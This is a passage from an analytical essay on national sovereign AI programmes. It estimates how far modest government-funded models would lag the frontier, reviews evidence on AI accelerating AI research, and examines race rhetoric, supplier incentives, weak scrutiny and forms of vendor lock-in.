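3. A country can close the gap only by building AI, because using other people's is not enough.
4. The sums that governments plan to spend are large enough to change the outcome.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. In their speeches, ministers emphasize the importance of AI and the danger of delay, but they seldom defend the claims about building and about money.

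### Prosperity and security

A country gets richer when its firms get better tools, even if firms abroad got them sooner. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth and a country stays one year behind in using it, the country ends up about 1 percent poorer than if it had kept up, and that gap grows only if the lag does. Woodward and Rogoyski add that small economies that export digital services could also lose customers to better-equipped rivals. That would be a real loss, but it would come from lacking good AI, whether domestic or foreign.

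Keeping up with rivals matters much more in security, because defenders have to cope with whatever attackers have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Models have improved a great deal since. Woodward and Rogoyski fear that states without access to the best models will become like underfunded organisations with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers and cannot make use of the new defences.

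They also point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A state that leaves these open is exposed whether or not it has a national model. Once it has fixed them, it needs the most capable defensive tool it can get, which is unlikely to be a home-built model that trails the frontier. So AI may well matter enormously to a country's standing, more clearly in security than in trade, without giving it a reason to build its own model.

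### The arithmetic of lagging

A simple calculation can estimate how far behind a modest national programme would be. Suppose the leading developer spends C dollars on training its best model this year and multiplies that budget by g every year, while a government spends a constant B dollars a year. Better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of h a year, and both sides use the same methods.

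METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines spending and methods into one quantity, "effective compute": how much computing it would have taken to match a newer model with the older methods. In year s the leader's effective compute is C × g^s × h^s. In year t the government's is B × h^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t − s gives the lag, meaning how many years earlier the leader had an equally good model:

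lag = (t × ln g + ln(C/B)) / (ln g + ln h)

If the leader's budget C is $1 billion and the government's budget B is $50 million, the lag depends on how fast training budgets grow and how fast methods improve. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's older work on training methods found that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, so h, the factor by which it falls each year, is about 2.83. The lag then starts near 1.6 years and grows by about 0.46 years each year because the leader's budget keeps growing. If the government also multiplied its budget by 2.4 every year, it would stay 1.6 years behind.

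Those inputs are now old. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Chip performance per dollar also rises about 49 percent a year, and since C and B are in dollars, ln 1.49 belongs in the denominator too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated gains from better methods at about sixfold a year. The table keeps the government's budget at $50 million throughout.

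| Inputs | C | g | h | Lag now | Lag after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates, no gain from cheaper chips | $1 billion | 2.4 | 2.83 | 1.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Newer costs and chip prices, older estimate for methods | $1 billion | 3.5 | 2.83 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Newer estimates throughout | $1 billion | 3.5 | 6 | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| A leader's whole compute budget instead of one training run | $40 billion | 4 | 6 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

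The newer estimates give a shorter lag, even though the leader's spending grows faster, because quicker progress in methods makes last year's frontier models cheap to reproduce. But the leader still outspends the government by at least as much. The government's effective compute starts at a twentieth of the leader's and falls to about a ten-thousandth after five years, whatever the value of h. To hold the lag steady, the government would have to spend $26 billion in the fifth year. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's total disclosed spending rarely passes a few hundred million dollars.

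A billion dollars is probably too high an estimate for a single run. The writer Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions. At $500 million, the lag would start at about eight months.

### Does know-how spread?

Under the formula, the government gets the leader's methods as soon as the leader has them. In practice, some know-how spreads through papers, published models and engineers who change jobs, but companies guard their newest methods. If every method reached the government a year late, its lag would be about half a year longer, based on the newer estimates.

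A government that had to discover the methods itself would also need to run its own experiments, so the fairer comparison would be with the leader's total research spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion that is growing fourfold a year. The last row of the table uses these figures, but it overstates the research budget because the total also includes the cost of serving customers.

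Small programmes may get less from a method even when they know it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements barely help at small scale but help a lot in large training runs. His subject is whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but the point also applies to a national programme that trains at a smaller scale than the leader.

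Comparing actual models shows how much know-how matters. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, used about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations in training. It scored 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 147.4 five months earlier using perhaps 120 times as much compute, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Given that gap, the formula would have put DeepSeek well over a year behind. South Korea's A.X K1 had a planned training budget of 2.5 × 10^24 calculations, not much less than DeepSeek's. In January 2026 it scored about as well on graduate-level science questions as OpenAI's first reasoning models had in autumn 2024, so it was more than a year behind on that test. The two teams had similar amounts of compute but very different lags, and the difference must come largely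 from what the teams knew.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The best reason for alarm is that know-how may soon stop spreading, because the leaders' own models produce it. A laboratory with a better model would find better methods faster and use them to build a still better model, while everyone else was left with the old methods. In the formula, the leader's h would then exceed the follower's. If the leader's methods improved sixfold a year and the government's threefold, the lag would grow by about 0.2 years each year, even if the government matched every increase in the leader's budget.

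The main evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team found Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

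The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it believes its know-how has not yet spread and is worth protecting.

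Two critics read the same speed-up differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing for their experiments, and that this extra compute deserves part of the credit. He uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

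and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is hardly reassuring for a small country. In the same model, a team as good as Anthropic's with a tenth of its research compute would progress only about 35 percent as fast.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more hopeful explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled late in 2025. Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain a year later, which would mean that a follower was catching up, not that a leader's advantage was compounding. The public scores fit this explanation well, but METR's staff saw the private data and still attributed most of the speedup to AI.

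The longer record does not show the American lead growing. Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of four to fourteen months. Chinese developers stayed this close with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's biggest, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. However, most of the longer record predates the acceleration that METR describes, so the lead could now be growing.

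By one measure, a lag of a few months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task, in a skilled person's working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model four months behind on this measure would handle tasks about half as long.

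### The models nobody can buy

Comparisons between countries nearly always use released models, but the leading companies have better ones they have not released. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). It includes three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). OpenAI's record, published two weeks earlier, also ends with an unreleased model that is ahead of its public ones (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

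A ministry that buys the best model on sale may therefore be several months behind the company that sold it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who adds that AI companies can run their models with far more compute than any customer, so they would also get more out of the same model. The gap matters most if unreleased models do most of the research, or if a government fears that another state has them.

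The fear of falling behind does not strengthen the case for a $50 million programme. If leads in AI compound, a country would need to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research computing to stay in contention, and a small national model would be irrelevant within a couple of years. If they do not, the country has time to copy the leaders. The fear is a better reason to negotiate access to the best models, or to pool much larger sums with other states, than to fund most of the programmes that governments have announced.

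### Using a technology without inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the most developed reason to doubt that a country must build its own AI to keep up. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and argues that countries gained on their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology widely. Such a technology, like electricity or computing, can be used in many industries. The usual explanation is that these countries dominated the most important new industry.

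In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much scientific research, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to America's many ordinary mechanical engineers and its standardised parts, which spread new machine tools across industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. Ding argues that the United States kept its lead because it trained many more software engineers and more of its businesses used computers.

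New technologies have usually taken decades to spread, which gives a late starter time. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it twenty years later. Countries that invent a technology have also found it hard to keep it to themselves. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but Samuel Slater memorized the design of a cotton mill and left for America in 1789.

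Ding has only three main cases, and AI may break the pattern in two ways. First, AI could help design better AI, so the inventor's lead has more chance to grow than it did with steam engines. Second, a foreign government can cut off access to a rented model, as Washington did when it withdrew Fable 5, whereas Britain could not shut down Slater's mill. Ding's theory therefore fits models that a country can download much better than models that it rents.

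Song and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for governments. They argue that states will fall behind if they fail to deploy AI at scale, whether or not they own frontier models. They recommend securing access to the best foreign models, spreading AI through public services and businesses, and building smaller models where local needs justify them. They still want enough domestic compute to keep hospitals and national security running if a supplier fails. The paper relies on national examples and does not measure whether the countries that deployed AI fastest gained the most. The Tony Blair Institute also takes large donations from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. But CSET, which has no such stake, gives similar advice.

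### What a free download does to the argument

A country can follow the frontier without training anything by using open-weight models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On the newer estimates, a government spending $50 million a year on its own model starts about ten months behind and falls further behind each year, so it would do better to download an open-weight model. To get and stay within four months by itself, it would need a training budget of about $320 million now, and would have to multiply that by 3.5 every year.

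The gap is wider in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Defence ministries have more reason than tax offices to worry about a gap of this length.

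Using foreign open models is cheaper than training new ones, but it depends on companies such as Meta and Alibaba continuing to release them, which they may not do. A government might reasonably keep a training team as insurance. The team could be just large enough to start building models if the releases stopped, instead of trying to match the frontier with every release. Fear of falling behind has often led governments to fund the more expensive goal of matching the frontier.

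### Algorithms and compute-heavy plans

Kaplan's December article is also relevant to what a national programme should buy. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. A reply in the thread says that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

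Several governments could afford that much computing. It is about forty times what SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, a run that took 1.8 million to 2.7 million GPU-hours. Forty such runs would take 72 million to 108 million GPU-hours, or roughly $140 million to $320 million at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. But a government that used ordinary methods to train on that much compute would get a much weaker model than Claude, because Anthropic's advantage is knowing how to use the compute.

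Most national plans start with buying hardware, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing frontier models such as GPT-4. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, $1 billion spent in 2026 will buy less than a third of the performance that the same money would buy in 2029. A country that needs chips now should still buy them, but one that buys them only because it fears falling behind by 2029 would get more for its money by waiting.

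Even the largest plans look small next to their backers' stated ambitions. A large European gigafactory is meant to have at least 100,000 advanced chips. If each did the work of four of Nvidia's older H100s, the site would have a little over a quarter of the capacity that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has today, and about a ninth of what Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have by January 2028, which is probably before any gigafactory opens. A site that size could train a good model, but it would be far too small to catch up with a company that is trying to stay ahead.

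Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Tadepalli's formula gives compute almost as much weight as labour. A country that wants its hospitals and tax offices to use AI heavily also needs compute somewhere to run the models. But Kaplan's figures undermine plans that treat a large cluster as a substitute for a skilled team.

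SK Telecom's second model, A.X K2, improved greatly on its predecessor within a year, although the company trained it on far fewer chips. Part of the gain came from newer chips and other developers' open models. The rest came from a team that had already built one large model and knew what to change. The Korean government was paying for that experience, and renting out the same GPUs would have produced little of it.

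## Why is the spending presented as inevitable?

A country that builds no AI of its own can stay fairly close to the frontier by using other people's models, yet many ministers speak as if a national programme were the only option. Their argument usually runs three claims together:

- Advanced AI will arrive whatever any one country does.
- Every country therefore has to take part.
- This programme is therefore unavoidable.

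Most governments can safely assume that AI will arrive, because nothing that Portugal or Ghana decides will stop developers in California or Hangzhou. The United States, China and the few companies that make advanced chips have much more influence, so when they call AI inevitable, it is partly an excuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, adds a "veneer of inevitability" and lets governments do little about the AI that already exists.

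The claim about taking part is vaguer, because a country can take part by using AI, regulating it, teaching people about it, adapting open models or training new ones, at costs ranging from a few million dollars to tens of billions. To justify a particular programme, a minister also has to show that it is a better response than anything else the same money could buy, and the arrival of AI is not evidence of that.

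British governments have shown that such spending is avoidable. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all. Dale (2025) notes this reversal in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, a survey of national programmes. AI was advancing quickly throughout, but the government's view of its budget had changed.

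### What researchers found in national strategies

Governments described AI as inevitable years before they spent large sums on it. For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 official documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, in which China, the United States, France and Germany set out their AI plans. They found the same story in all four countries: AI is an unstoppable break with the past, international competition makes it necessary, its effects are uncertain, and so the nation needs strong leadership. China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition", and German officials warned that "the fast beat the slow".

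Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this story is inconsistent. If AI is a force of nature, leaders can do little about it, but the same governments also asked for support in steering it. Their plans also differed a great deal. Germany concentrated on manufacturing, France on fields such as health and clean transport, the Trump administration on removing rules, and China on public order. If four governments could respond to the same force with different programmes, it did not dictate any of them. The study relies on close reading and includes no counts. All four countries also had ambitions to lead, so some talk of leadership was to be expected.

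Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence*, covered 33 countries. They combined a qualitative reading of the narratives with structural topic modelling, in which software finds words that tend to appear together and estimates how prominent each topic is in each document. They identified six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time, and four roles that governments wanted to play: enabler, leader, regulator and user. A government can fill the last two roles without owning a data centre.

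*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) is the most detailed work on urgency. It analyses 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. The researchers also interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers sat on three drafting committees for six months. The strategies repeatedly paired hopes with fears. Belgium's government promised that AI would free people for family and creativity, then warned that "we are at risk of falling behind". One adviser told the researchers that the goal was to create "something like a political mandate for action".

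Bucher and colleagues checked their reading with software that scores words as positive or negative. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller share of warnings in most documents. Iceland put its warnings near the start, Belgium and Austria spread theirs throughout, and Germany used its stronger language in the later pages. The researchers do not claim that this language frightened readers or led parliaments to vote for more money, and these findings cannot show either effect.

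All 22 of these strategies predate ChatGPT, and their budgets were modest by today's standards. France budgeted €1.5 billion for its 2018 plan and Germany €3 billion, each over several years. Governments used much the same language when they were spending far less, so the language alone cannot explain why spending grew.

### Speeches since 2025

When Keir Starmer launched Britain's AI plan in January 2025, he said, "We must move fast and take action to win the global race." The plan urged Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", a slogan that leaves out the option of profiting by adapting good models made elsewhere. A month later in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was far from over as she presented the EU's €200 billion in AI investment. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included other countries in the race, stating that "it is imperative that the United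 States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

Singapore's government spends heavily on AI without much of this language. Its 2023 strategy, subtitled *AI for the Public Good*, described a shift "from opportunity to necessity", but most of the strategy was about helping workers, companies and public agencies use AI well. Dale puts the government's investment at more than $743 million over five years. Singapore also funds the SEA-LION models because it sees a gap in Southeast Asian languages. The need to use AI well gave the government a reason to fund these models, but also limited how much it should spend on them.

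### Who urges governments to build?

Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly urged governments to build their own AI infrastructure. Dale reads this as a search for the "next deep pockets" after the big cloud companies. At London Tech Week in June 2025, Huang called Britain's AI researchers the "envy of the world" but complained that the country lacked infrastructure. Within days Britain had pledged £1 billion for AI computing, though ministers hardly needed persuading, since they had already promised a twentyfold increase in public AI computing that January. The pledge was still good for Nvidia, which told investors in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion from sovereign AI that financial year, over twice as much as the year before.

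The model developers followed in May 2025, when OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres at home and provide a localised ChatGPT to their citizens. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the programme. Dale reports that the American cloud companies announce another multi-billion-dollar foreign data centre every few weeks, and always present it as support for the host country's sovereignty.

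Consultancies earn money at several stages of these programmes. Deloitte coordinates Abu Dhabi's government cloud, and Accenture employs the two researchers who devised a formula for scoring national sovereignty. A firm that might be paid to run a programme has a reason to recommend it. Domestic developers also benefit. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, French politicians called for more support for Mistral.

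Ministers have their own incentive to announce spending, because they get the credit immediately, while the bills and the results arrive years later, often under someone else. This may be why governments announce the same money more than once. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis studied the French press and social media from 2012 to 2022 and found that digital companies and the government strongly influenced how people discussed AI, although other voices also got a hearing.

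Suppliers' warnings can be right even though they profit from the spending. Huang was correct that most countries have little computing power, and the June 2026 shutdown showed that the risk of relying on foreign suppliers is real. A fairer test is whether people with nothing to sell agree. They often support a modest amount of domestic computing for sensitive work, as Woodward and Rogoyski do. There is much less support among them for huge clusters meant to train frontier models, which earn suppliers the most.

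### Is China racing?

Many of these speeches borrow from a larger story in which the United States and China are racing to AGI and the winner will dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputed this story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he writes that it started out as a fiction and in important ways still is one, because a country cannot race alone and China mostly does not present AI development in those terms. He argues that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

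Ó hÉigeartaigh's case rests partly on Chinese policy. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that the government cares more about getting factories and businesses to use AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI. The government also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agreed in October that China did not yet appear to be racing, at least in public.

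Some of the warnings about falling behind China come from companies that stand to benefit from the response. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google telling the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition.

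Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that its article credits with shaping the Biden administration's view of China.

There is also evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares American, Chinese and EU government documents and concludes that they point to an intensifying race between the US and China, with the EU closer to a bystander. It suggests that the pursuit of status may be one cause. A state can compete for status without believing that the race has a finish line. American alarm began with a Chinese government document, the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the cold-war framing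 largely to state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as a security matter, so companies did not invent it alone.

The evidence since early 2025 is mixed. Amadori and colleagues cite a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics announced by the Bank of China, and reports that Beijing warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. A secret state programme would not appear in public documents, although the data centres it needed would be hard to hide.

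Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese state is well supported, since China has not publicly made being first to AGI a national goal. His argument is weaker if it is read as denying serious competition, because Chinese developers are only months behind the American leaders. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the rivalry is real but calls the race story incomplete. A writer for Australia's Lowy Institute similarly describes a close pursuit with no clear end point.

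Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the United States wins the AI race if "the world runs on the American technology stack". On that definition, a government that buys a sovereign data centre full of Nvidia chips helps America win. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) describes Washington as pressing governments to choose quickly between American and Chinese technology, though many have long preferred to deal with both.

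### How the story could come true

A false belief about a race can start a real one. Suppose that two governments can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each values the result at 4, and if both race, at 2. A government that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Both would rather avoid a race. But each has to guess what the other will do, and if p is the probability it gives to the other holding back, then

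holding back is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Holding back is the better choice only if a government is more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back too. A story that lowers both governments' confidence from 80 percent to 60 percent is therefore enough to start the race it describes, and each will then see the other's spending as proof that the story was true all along. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever governments race only to avoid being left behind.

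Transformer reports one sign of this. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. China's huge spending on its own chips looks like another sign, since American export controls made it more urgent. But Beijing had set out to reduce its reliance on foreign chips well before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the spending.

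The same loop can occur among middle powers even without hostility between them. Each new programme makes the next one look more normal. When a finance department asks why the country needs a data centre, the minister can now answer that 67 other countries already have a project. Bucher and colleagues found European governments using the same storylines, and suggest that policymakers who stick to the standard wording are harder to blame if things go wrong. Bareis and Katzenbach add that once a government has promised to lead, it comes under pressure to deliver, and the investment gradually becomes an obligation.

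### How much scrutiny do the programmes get?

If urgency does damage, it is probably by cutting short comparison with other uses of the money. There are signs that urgency affects legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of American hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who often invoked hostility between nations, and several senators who then repeated the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. The hearings were public, though, and critics could reply.

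In October 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, opened a 30-day consultation on the new national strategy and called it a "sprint". More than 11,000 people and organisations responded. The government set this short deadline for the public but took until 2026 to publish the strategy.

The clearest case of urgency replacing analysis is the EU's Chips Act, though it concerns chips rather than AI. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it skipped the usual impact assessment, saying there was no time to compare the costs and benefits of different options. The law aims for Europe to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030. Dale reports that the European Court of Auditors later found the strategy "deeply disconnected from reality", and the Commission's own forecast for 2030 was under 12 percent. An assessment in 2022 might have shown that the target was out of reach in time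 to change it.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories also went through a short legislative process, because the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the regulation under a treaty article that only requires it to consult the European Parliament. National parliaments can still refuse to provide their countries' share of the money, so they may yet scrutinize the plans.

Auditors tend to accept the goal of catching up in AI and examine how well governments pursue it, so they rarely ask whether the money should have been spent on something else. In a 2024 report on the EU's AI ambitions, the European Court of Auditors criticised weak coordination and poor tracking of results, and called for "increased, more focused investment". France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the French strategy in November 2025 and likewise urged the government to build on its successes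 and catch up where it was late.

A new supercomputer in Edinburgh would not fix the problems that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025, when it examined plans to spread AI through government departments. The committee reported that an estimated 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated and that poor data was holding the plans back.

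## Does sovereign AI reduce dependence on foreign suppliers?

Auditors rarely ask whether a programme has made the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, although autonomy is one of the main reasons governments give for funding these programmes. CNAS found in August 2026 that more than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those projects involve an American company. American companies are therefore involved in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45 percent of infrastructure projects, and its true share is probably higher, because CNAS marks the chips as "not specified" when a government has not named them.

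### Projects with no foreign partner

Between April and August, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent. About half of the projects added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. This could mean that governments are becoming more independent, or only disclosing less.

Some CNAS entries appear incomplete. CNAS lists 11 partners for South Korea's A.X K1, all of them Korean, but SK Telecom trained the model on more than a thousand Nvidia GPUs. Under its methodology, CNAS counts any company whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal partnership, so Nvidia belongs on that list. Spain's 1HealthAI has only Spanish and EU partners because it is still waiting for its supercomputer, and its list will probably get longer when the machine arrives.

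Most new projects are also at an early stage, and four-fifths of them are infrastructure, where foreign chips are hardest to avoid. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any compute project outside China working without American technology in the near term. Some of the change may still be real, since more governments now train models from scratch and no longer need a foreign base model. The best test would be to recheck the same entries once the governments have bought their hardware.

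Owning hardware gives a government time to respond if a foreign supplier cuts it off. A hosted model can disappear in an evening, as Fable 5 did in June 2026, but GPUs that a ministry owns keep working after an embargo and go out of date over several years. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of the American stack to another, which understates this benefit. How well a government can use the extra time depends on how hard it is to change supplier.

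### Seven kinds of lock-in

Large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI servers over about five or six years. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, a chip bought today will offer about a seventh as much computing per dollar as a new one in five years. A government that wants to keep a €1 billion cluster up to date therefore has to spend roughly €200 million a year, mostly with the same few suppliers. It can use older chips for longer by moving them to lighter work, such as translation. Each replacement also lets it switch to another chip maker, if its software can run on the new chips.

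Engineers have written code for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform since 2007. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that moving to AMD or Intel would require extensive rewriting. This dependence has no end date and grows with every program written for CUDA and every engineer who knows only that system. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, runs on several makers' chips, so ordinary code often needs only modest changes to move. The finely tuned code behind large training runs is much harder to move. A government can make it easier to switch suppliers by requiring bidders to run the same test programs and by giving its engineers a second kind of chip to work on. France's Adastra2 takes the second approach with AMD processors, although AMD is also American.

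Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to spending for one to five years, and many charge a fee for moving data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000, which is little for a government. The three largest American providers dropped the fee in 2024 for customers who leave completely, but Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Rebuilding services around another company's databases and security tools costs more than moving the data. From 12 January 2027 the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching, but providers may still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Shorter contracts, standard data formats and rehearsing a move would help more than banning the charges.

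A ministry can adapt a closed model to its own language, but it cannot keep the adapted version when the contract ends. Some countries also give suppliers data in exchange for access. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data, which would be hard to get back. A government that keeps its training examples and test questions can use them to adapt another model. Open weights offer more protection, but their licences can also exclude some users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives companies based in the EU no rights to the released models, because it excludes them from any model that handles both images and text.

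American export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that its licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China, Macau and other embargoed countries even when they operate elsewhere (law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). A data-centre owner in Malaysia therefore cannot count on selling its used GPUs to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. The rules have no expiry date, and Washington can change them after the sale. Buying from non-American suppliers only partly avoids these rules, which can also cover foreign-made chips if the factory uses American equipment.

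Investing in land and grid connections ties a government to having a data centre more than to any one supplier, because another company can take over the building. A substation lasts for decades, so a site can outlive several generations of chips. But the government cannot move the site if the tenant leaves. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project on its own initiative. Governments can share this risk with the tenant by requiring minimum payments. In Ohio, the utility AEP now makes large new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

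Ministers who have announced a national project suffer politically if they end it. A treaty can make cancelling even harder. Britain's new government wanted to abandon Concorde in 1964, but the 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and ministers feared that France would sue. The aircraft entered service in 1976. A programme is much easier to end if its rules state in advance when funding will stop. In South Korea's AI model competition, for example, the ministry drops teams at every stage.

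### What "sovereign" products provide

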